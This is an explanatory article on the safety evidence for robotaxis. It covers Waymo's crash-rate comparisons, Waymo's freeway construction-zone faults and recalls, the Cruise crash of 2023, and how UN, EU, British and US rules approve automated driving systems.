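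Officials can also close an area to driverless cars by sending the company an electronic message. Under the adopted text, the company has two minutes to order its cars to leave or avoid the area. The cars then need time to drive out, which could take much longer in a power failure with junctions blocked. Jacobs describes a stricter rule, under which companies must be able to move their vehicles out within two minutes.

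Thirty seconds is a demanding standard for a call centre, but a car at 70 mph covers 940 m in that time. Slade's ride through the closed lane would have been over before the company had to answer. The limit also applies only to emergency officials, so if the same thing happened today, it would cover the officer in the patrol car but not the couple in the back seat. For passengers, the deployment rules require a two-way link but set no time within which anyone must answer.

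## What the crash record of driverless cars can and cannot justify

On the superior-safety view, a driverless car needs no authorisation beyond a good enough crash record. Waymo's record is by far the fullest. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

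### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag goes off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The figures include crashes that other people caused, and they count injuries to people in the Waymo, in another car or on foot. Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers covering the same distance.

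Waymo's count of three such crashes is small enough for chance to matter. A fleet with an expected count of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance could plausibly have had three, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. For injuries of any kind, Waymo's count is about 183, and the same calculation gives a much narrower range of 79% to 85%. These ranges account for chance but not for errors in the figures for human drivers.

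Waymo's researchers published earlier versions of this analysis, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. The later paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types it examined was significantly more common. The 271-million-mile figures come from applying the reviewed method to newer data.

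### Who the human drivers are

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. The researchers count only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

Federal researchers estimate that people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides human drivers' injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage on injuries would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is still large. Waymo does not make the same correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too.

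A simple mistake can distort comparisons in the other direction, against robotaxis. In 2022 the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first makes robotaxis look nearly twice as bad as they are.

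A more serious objection is that the human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo can partly answer this. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than those from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little. The biggest reductions are also at intersections, where ordinary emergency braking helps much less than it does in rear-end crashes.

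Waymo's figures are evidence that its cars are safer than present traffic, which includes drunk and tired drivers. A pedestrian might reasonably want to know whether they are also safer than a careful driver, but crash records cannot yet settle that because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

Injury figures are also harder to interpret because a robotaxi on its way to collect someone has no one inside who could be injured. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, finds that 52% of driverless crashes in federal reports involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with people inside, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

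That finding is about how bad the crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo also points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags have fallen by as much as crashes with injuries. Empty cars probably make the injury figures look somewhat better, but they can't explain most of the reduction.

### What independent researchers found

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that every operator has to send to NHTSA, which include trivial contacts that no motorist would mention to the police. The researchers removed duplicates, read the description of each remaining crash from 2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard.

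Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which drove almost 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.1.

The advantage varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, over which people would have had roughly two crashes. Waymo's own comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. This doesn't contradict the IIHS figure, because the two studies cover different years and outcomes, but anyone who quotes a single percentage should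 say which crashes it counts.

Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Jang finds a similar pattern across all the operators. For every 100 fairly severe crashes in which someone rear-ended a driverless car, there were about 12 in which a driverless car rear-ended another vehicle. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal.

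Jang also found reason to be careful with the crash reports, whose descriptions the companies write. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. A language model that read only the descriptions identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in just seven of these, even though its instructions were to go by the points of contact. Jang therefore used the recorded damage for the rear-end result. Teoh and colleagues relied on people reading the descriptions, which may have understated the robotaxi's role in some crashes. However, their main result depends on the number of crashes rather than who caused them.

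### Companies that do not publish their mileage

The IIHS study also counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 involving Zoox. It could not calculate a crash rate for either company because American companies have to report their crashes but not how far they drive without a human driver, and only Waymo volunteers that figure.

Tesla discloses less about its crashes than Waymo does. In 2025 it had the descriptions in its robotaxi crash reports redacted as confidential business information, so outsiders could not analyse them as the IIHS researchers had analysed Waymo's. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin. Tesla and Zoox both say that their technology is safer than human drivers, but neither has published enough information for others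 to verify this.

Even less crash data is available for Baidu, Pony.ai and the other Chinese operators. They announce rides and fleet sizes, but China has no public database of individual robotaxi crashes like the American one, so Baidu's 3.2 million driverless rides in a quarter can't be turned into a crash rate.

One company's crash record also cannot show that another company's cars are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco and found about 14 crashes per million miles for Waymo and around 60 for Cruise. Its estimates of the human rate ranged from about 15 to 50, depending on the source, so Cruise's rate could be anywhere from slightly above the human rate to four times as high. Yet in April 2023 Cruise had announced that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers.

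Crash counts can make an operator look more or less safe than it is unless they are compared with miles driven. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. Waymo probably also drives most of the miles, so its share of crashes alone does not show that its cars are less safe than other operators'. In Los Angeles, accidents involving its cars tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but a Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that the company's crash rate per mile was falling. IIHS has asked NHTSA to make every operator report its mileage in a standard form, which would fix much of this problem with little effort.

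### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

People fear deaths most, but deaths are too rare for even Waymo's mileage to show whether driverless cars are less deadly than human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how many miles would be needed, using an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at exactly the human rate r. The chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than people, that chance has to fall to 5%, which happens when rn is about 3. So

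n = 3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's 271.3 million miles through June almost exactly match this figure. Waymo says its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, so the total had probably passed 360 million by early December 2026.

But the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, and Waymo's are not. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit and killed him. In neither case did the Waymo run into anyone. Still, the other comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, and it would be inconsistent to start excluding them here. Each death raises the distance required:

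| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence of being no worse than people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

With two deaths, 360 million miles are not enough to show that a fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. The test is somewhat harsh, because the national rate counts each death once, while a fleet's rate includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. The required distance also depends on which human rate is used. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would lower the requirement to about 470 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately, and includes them with serious injuries.

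Showing that a fleet is no worse than people is also a weak standard. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, researchers would need about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo would need 42 years to drive that far at 4 million miles a week, and it would have replaced its software many times long before then. Even 275 million miles would take 69 weeks, and Waymo pools all software versions in its published figures because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse.

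In practice, the case that these cars kill fewer people rests on evidence from less severe crashes. It is a good case, because the cars had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths where human drivers would have had 58, which would be very surprising if the cars were equally deadly. It assumes that serious crashes lead to deaths about as often for driverless cars as for human drivers. That is reasonable at city speeds on the streets where Waymo has its record, but it might not be at 70 mph.

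### One fault in every car

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but robotaxis in the same fleet share their software. If one car responds incorrectly to a row of cones, the others probably will too.

At half a million rides a week, a fault that affects one ride in 100,000 would appear about five times a week. A fault could also go unnoticed for months and then affect many cars at once, as happened when a power failure in San Francisco stalled Waymos across the city. The usual confidence intervals treat crashes as independent events, so they understate the risk of many cars failing at once.

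Shared software also has an advantage, since one update can correct every car faster than anyone could retrain a city's human drivers. The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo recalled 444 cars in February 2024 after two minor collisions in Arizona, and 1,212 in May 2025 after cars hit gates and chains. By the time the second recall became public, every affected car already had the new software.

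But the update has to work. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had driven past stopped school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### People the average leaves out

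Waymo's record on city streets gives little sign that its cars have made the road more dangerous for any one group, which a fall in total injuries could hide. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. The smallest improvement, 48%, was in injury crashes where one vehicle ran into the back of another, so drivers near a Waymo in a queue of traffic seem to benefit least.

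Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS study includes freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a comparison. The figures, however good, therefore don't cover people who work on freeways.

Crash reports leave out near misses, though they include many trivial bumps. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. If a Waymo drives its passengers through a closed lane at 70 mph and hits nothing, the trip adds only miles to the record, which slightly lowers the company's crash rate.

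### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A crash rate also counts each crash as a single event, although what a car does afterwards can matter as much as the impact. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before it stopped. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

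Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, and it is how many driverless cars reach a minimal risk condition. According to a January 2024 report commissioned by Cruise from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car carried out the pullover manoeuvre its designers had approved for that situation. The engineers who analysed the crash for the report thought that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

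In a table of crash rates, this is one serious-injury crash started by another driver, and the entry would be the same if the car had stayed where it was. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. Millions of miles of driving on public roads had not revealed the fault, presumably because the situation that exposed it had rarely occurred.

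### Waymo on the freeways, April to November 2026

Waymo's trouble with construction zones developed more slowly. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. The company limited freeway driving in the affected situations. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo paused freeway rides altogether to update the software, as FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported. The frightening ride Elliot Slade described also took place in May.

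Waymo's safety board approved a recall of 3,871 cars on 8 June, according to Jacobs in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*. According to the recall notice, the cars may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. The second possible cause is a matter of priorities, much like the weights that planning software uses to score possible paths, and people set those weights before the car leaves the depot.

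Waymo began restoring freeway rides on 29 July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*) and added Austin in September. But from 1 October its cars entered closed lanes another 11 times, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, which cites an NHTSA document.

On 5 November three Waymos drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, by the account in Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another tried to overtake two highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. Waymo changed where its cars could drive on 6 November to reduce the risk, and three more entries followed on 9 November. (The accounts don't agree on every detail. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps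 Stack Up* mentions only one car on 5 November.)

California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the order six days later. According to CBS News, the department noted that the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after the corrections that followed May. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five of the 13 operating areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

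On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which cover its whole driverless fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no remedy ready when it announced the recall. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's signal and then something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on 6 November. California's order has no end date, and the department won't consider lifting it until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

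### A strong average and a fault that came back

Waymo's supporters can say that its cars prevent many injuries and that nobody was hurt in the closed lanes. Waymo estimated, when its cars were driving 4 million miles a week, that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The company told Engadget that the November recalls were "standard steps" in refining its technology (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). The size of a recall is also a poor measure of danger, because even a minor fault in shared software affects every car.

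The absence of injuries in the 11 autumn incidents is weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. If each entry had a probability p of hurting someone, the chance of no injuries in 11 entries would be (1 − p)^11, which falls below 5% only when p exceeds about 24%. The incidents are therefore compatible with an injury risk as high as nearly one in four per entry. The true risk is probably far lower, since many closed lanes are empty for much of their length, but 11 entries are too few to show that.

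It is also hard to tell whether the June fix helped, because Waymo has not published the freeway mileage needed to calculate a rate per mile. Its cars entered construction zones 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If they drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, the rate may have dropped considerably. The fix did not remove the fault, though Waymo had judged it good enough for the cars to carry passengers.

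Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, is among the most persistent critics of reliance on averages. He argues that aggregate safety dashboards can work as public relations because they understate unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. He attributes the freeway trouble to Waymo's move towards end-to-end software, which learns from examples. He says such software can mishandle a subtle detail, such as a gap between two cones, when something familiar appears in an unfamiliar setting. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue that a car should also be required not to drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people, whatever its total number of crashes.

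We already apply something like their standard to people. A driver who has driven for 30 years without an accident still gets a ticket for running a red light, and her record doesn't cancel it.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, replies to critics of this kind that we expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' crash record (*GHSA's New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). He is right that perfection is the wrong test, and a regulator that took every Waymo off the road over the construction zones would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. But Koopman's argument requires only that a company stop a dangerous behaviour once it knows about it, as a human driver would also have to do.

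California's order fits the evidence fairly well because it leaves the cars on city streets, where hundreds of millions of miles of driving support their use, and removes them from freeways, where there is no comparison with human drivers and the same fault kept recurring. IIHS's president, David Harkey, similarly accepts that the cars are safer than people "on a limited scale", but says the present data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

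### Whether lower risk can replace consent

The best argument that a crash record can justify driverless cars comes from contractualism, a moral theory that asks whether we could justify a policy to each person it affects. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends judging risky policies by the prospects they give each person beforehand. A mass vaccination that will certainly harm a few children can be justifiable to every child, because each has a better chance of staying healthy with it than without it. Similarly, if driverless cars make every pedestrian less likely to be hurt, each pedestrian has a good reason to accept the cars, even though nobody asked them.

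On this argument, the improvement has to reach each person, not just the average person. A pedestrian in Phoenix has fairly good evidence that Waymo's cars lower her risk. A man laying tarmac on Route 101 at night has no such evidence, and he knows that the cars have repeatedly driven into sites like his. An 82% drop in injuries across five cities doesn't show that the cars make him safer.

A good crash record gives pedestrians a reason to agree to driverless cars, but it doesn't mean they have agreed. Surgeons need a patient's consent even when an operation has excellent results. Passers-by on a street can't each have a veto, so someone has to decide for them. The crash record is the best evidence that person could have, but they must still decide how much risk is acceptable and whether a fault that has come back twice is a reason to stop. The record also always describes software that the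 company may since have replaced.

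## How regulators approve driving systems in advance

In most places, a public authority now decides on behalf of passers-by, and its approval covers every later use of the brakes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs cars that need no driver, originally defined braking for an emerging hazard as a function delivered "over a time constant of milliseconds". It also sets out what a manufacturer must prove before a car may do this by itself.

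Jurisdictions differ widely in what someone must judge before a driving system is used. In the European Union, an official must be satisfied that the whole system is acceptably safe. In the US state of Georgia, the owner registers and insures the car and certifies that it meets existing law.

### Two treaties and a confusion over dates

EU countries, Japan and South Korea use type approval, in which an authority examines a model before the manufacturer may sell it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government investigates later if something seems wrong. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted two matching rules for driving systems at Level 3 and above, one for type approval and one for self-certification.

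UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement. Regulations under this agreement bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise each other's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether to write this template into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) states that members are expected to start that process, and that a country that finds it cannot adopt the text must explain why in writing.

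In early December 2026, Regulation 185 is legally still a draft. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which is wrong for Regulation 185. Regulation 26 did not need the six-month objection period, because the forum's vote established it, but it does not bind carmakers until a country adopts it.

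### What a manufacturer has to show

Both texts require the system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Most of their other provisions concern how a company proves that its system meets this standard.

The company first needs a safety management system, meaning the procedures and people through which it finds hazards, decides what to do about them and checks that this was done. Auditors examine this system for the whole life of the product. They judge the organisation because the authority will never see most of the decisions that engineers make.

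The central document is the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For the woman in a dark coat at dusk, part of it might run as follows:

1. The claim is that the car avoids pedestrians at dusk on streets with a 50 km/h limit.
2. The argument is that it detects dark clothing far enough away to stop, and drives more slowly when it cannot.
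3. The evidence is a set of detection distances at different light levels, with braking results and a record of the cases that went badly.

An assessor can challenge any of the three. For instance, the detection tests may have used only adults, or the argument may assume a dry road.

Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A simulator can run the dusk scene 10,000 times with different coats, but the results mean little if its simulated camera works better in the dark than the real one, so the rules require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. Track tests use real sensors on a few staged scenes, and tests on public roads add situations that nobody thought to stage. The authority may demand demonstrations or further tests.

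After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, investigate safety problems and report them. Crashes are too rare to give good warning on their own, so the European Commission has proposed also tracking signs of danger such as short following distances. In a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, following distance distinguished crashes from ordinary driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An authority that tracked these signs might notice a deteriorating fleet before anyone was hurt.

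Finally, each car must record safety-relevant events in a form that investigators can retrieve and read.

The texts contain few numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the January draft, quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and notes that none of them sets a quantitative threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits technology that changes quickly, because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date and companies could tune their cars to pass it. It also depends heavily on how good the assessor is. Britain has already pointed out that Regulation 185 has no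 provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

The drafters also had to decide who counts as a road user. The group Sentient Futures proposed including animals, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. The text already lists animal behaviour among the things a car must handle, so the dispute was over the definition. The forum postponed that decision.

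### Handing the car back to its user

The rules on users mostly cover handovers between the user and the software. The car must immediately indicate whether the user has succeeded in switching the system on. It must also manage the change back to manual driving and guard against foreseeable misuse, for example by disabling the manual controls while the system drives. If a handover fails, the car tries to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' term for the minimal risk condition.

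The details are unsettled. In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They wrote that the text is unclear about when a system-initiated handover begins. They also warned that manufacturers could misread it as requiring the car to start handing over whenever the user asks, even if the user is unfit to drive.

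Under their proposals, the car would give a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration throughout the handover, and would strengthen the warning if the user did not respond as expected. Any film the car was showing would stop when the handover began, but music could continue. The software would gradually reduce its control as the user took over, and could increase it again if the car became unsteady. If time ran out, the car would stop, or resume driving itself if the user had started the handover.

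They would also change the test of whether the user is ready. Instead of having to touch the steering wheel, the user would have to be in a position to work the controls, look at the areas that matter for driving and respond appropriately to the transfer. This is an improvement, given that drivers in Merat's simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. But a new working group has until January 2029 to deliver its amendments, so the first approvals under Regulation 185 may well use the weaker wording.

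The group's list also includes remote staff. Britain suggested considering rules for how a car should behave when expected remote help does not arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power failure.

### One cut-in, judged three ways

A regulator has to turn "competent and careful", which sounds like a description of a person, into something testable. It can do so in broadly three ways, which can produce different judgements of the same event.

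Suppose an automated car is travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway when a car doing 80 km/h moves into its lane. The gap is closing at 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s. When the other car is 30 cm over the line, it is 9.2 m ahead, which leaves 1.1 seconds to a collision.

The first method is a response-time model. UN Regulation 157, the Level 3 motorway rule, includes a simulated driver who notices another car once it has drifted 37.5 cm from its usual path. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 to start braking, and 0.6 more to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s². If the other car drifts sideways at 1 m/s, then with ordinary lane and vehicle widths this driver notices about 0.7 seconds before the 30 cm point. That is too late to avoid a collision, and the two cars touch at a difference in speed of roughly 16 km/h. Under the model, the collision therefore counts as one that a skilled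 human could not have prevented, and an automated car that also collided would not fail for it.

The second is a scenario test with a fixed pass mark. The EU's 2022 rules require a fully automated car to avoid a vehicle cutting in whenever the time to collision at the 30 cm point is at least

time = v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 ÷ 2

where v is the closing speed in m/s. The rule assumes braking at 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds to start braking and 0.3 seconds to reach full force. At 8.3 m/s the answer is 0.94 seconds. Since 1.1 is more than that, the car must avoid the collision, provided the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A car that performed exactly as the formula assumes would stop closing the gap with about 1.3 m to spare.

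A safety case starts with the moments before the emergency. The slower car may have been coming up behind a lorry, in which case a careful driver would have expected it to pull out. If the automated car had begun slowing at 1.5 m/s² two seconds before the other car crossed the line, the gap at the crossing would have been 12.2 m and the closing speed 19 km/h. At that speed the cars would have been 2.3 seconds from a collision, which is enough time to avoid an emergency.

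| Method | What the assessor asks | Result for this cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Response-time model | Would the model driver have crashed too? | Yes, so a collision is excusable |
| Scenario test | Was there more than the minimum time? | Yes, so the car must avoid it |
| Safety case | Does the car avoid getting into such situations, and cope when it does? | Depends on the manufacturer's evidence |

The response-time model has the weakest support. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) applied Regulation 157's two driver models to 38 real near-crashes where another vehicle cut in. One model generally braked later than the actual drivers and crashed in three cases where the drivers had avoided a crash. The other braked much earlier than the drivers and seemed oversensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues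 conclude that such models need substantial improvement if regulations are to include them. The sample is small and covers only cut-ins, but cut-ins are one of the situations the models are meant for.

The scenario test is clear and hard to dispute, but it covers only the situations someone listed, and its results depend on the values chosen for them. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) notes that Regulation 157's method assumes specific ways of describing its three types of scenario without considering alternatives. The EU's allowance of 0.1 seconds is also a standard for machines rather than people, since no human driver could meet it.

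*Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises simulated tests for concentrating on avoiding collisions and neglecting good driving more broadly. A safety case captures the meaning of "careful" best of the three, because it can include the way a good driver eases off without thinking. However, the manufacturer chooses how careful driving is measured. Guidance proposed in July 2026 would confirm that manufacturers have this choice. They should explain how they apply the concept, but may combine methods and need not treat any one as better, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Two cars could then meet the same standard under quite different interpretations of it. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027.

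### Risk in numbers in the European Union

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles are more specific than the UN's. They define "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation for putting a system on the market.

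A fleet averaging 40 km/h would cover 400 million km, or about 250 million miles, in 10 million hours. To show with 95% confidence that it met the target of no more than one death per 10 million hours, it would need to drive roughly three times that distance without a death. No company can do this before launch, so the manufacturer has to use evidence from tests, simulation and less serious events to argue that its system meets the target.

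Some rules come close to authorising particular split-second decisions. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. If a child stepped out from behind a van, a car travelling at 50 km/h could therefore hit the child at 30 km/h and still meet that requirement. Slowing down more may be physically impossible in some cases, but officials still decided in advance, on the child's behalf, how much slowing would be enough.

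They also settled part of the debate over whom a car should protect. The software may not weigh people by personal characteristics or prioritise the lives of people inside the car over those of people outside. The "egoist" setting on the ethical knob would therefore be unlawful in these vehicles.

The car must log events such as the start of emergency braking, a request to remote staff or a collision, along with the software version running at the time. Investigators can use the log to establish the order of events, but not whether the brakes responded quickly enough, because the time stamps may be wrong by a second either way. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 m in one second. To assess the brakes' response, investigators would need more finely timed data, such as a crash recorder's.

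Under the rules, the authority examines the manufacturer's documents through targeted spot checks and tests. Approval means the authority accepts the remaining risk for entry into service, while the manufacturer stays responsible for safety over the system's lifetime. Member states still decide where and how such vehicles may operate.

Manufacturers that use the EU's special scheme for driverless vehicles may also register no more than 1,500 of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) takes a step towards lifting that cap, but only for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. The cap remains in place for robotaxis for now.

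### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's central test is in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which largely follows the Law Commissions' proposals. A minister may authorise a vehicle only if its makers intended one of its features to drive with nobody monitoring, and if that feature can do so "safely and legally". "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

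"Acceptably" is vague, so the act also requires the minister to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with the vehicles than without them. A car could meet the first aim and still undermine the second, for example if cheap robotaxis drew people off trains and greatly increased traffic. Few other regimes address the effect on overall road safety.

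The minister must consult organisations representing businesses, road users and road safety, and must lay the principles before Parliament. The act became law in May 2024, but most of it needs detailed regulations. The government aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. It also planned to permit small pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026.

### Self-certification and permits in the United States

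American federal standards mostly set performance requirements for equipment, such as mirrors, brakes and windscreens, on the assumption that a human will use it. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicle complies, and no federal official has to judge how well the software drives.

A conventional car fitted with sensors easily meets federal vehicle standards, so installing a new driving system in one does not lead to a federal review. Rather oddly, Zoox's robotaxi was reviewed because it has no steering wheel or pedals and so does not fit the standards. NHTSA looked into the company's claim that the vehicle complied. In August 2025 the agency closed that inquiry and exempted the vehicles for demonstration purposes, but not for commercial service. Zoox applied separately for a commercial exemption, which normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

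Under self-certification, a car can launch without a regulator's prior approval. NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Cybercab the day after the car launched in Austin, whereas a type-approval authority would have had to approve the car before its first ride.

Federal change has been slow. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's powers over automated driving and replace much of the patchwork of state rules. NHTSA has asked for comments by 31 July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones. The United States supported the UN texts, but Sidley thinks it almost certainly won't copy them into law. US statute requires safety standards to be specific and objective, and safety cases don't meet either requirement.

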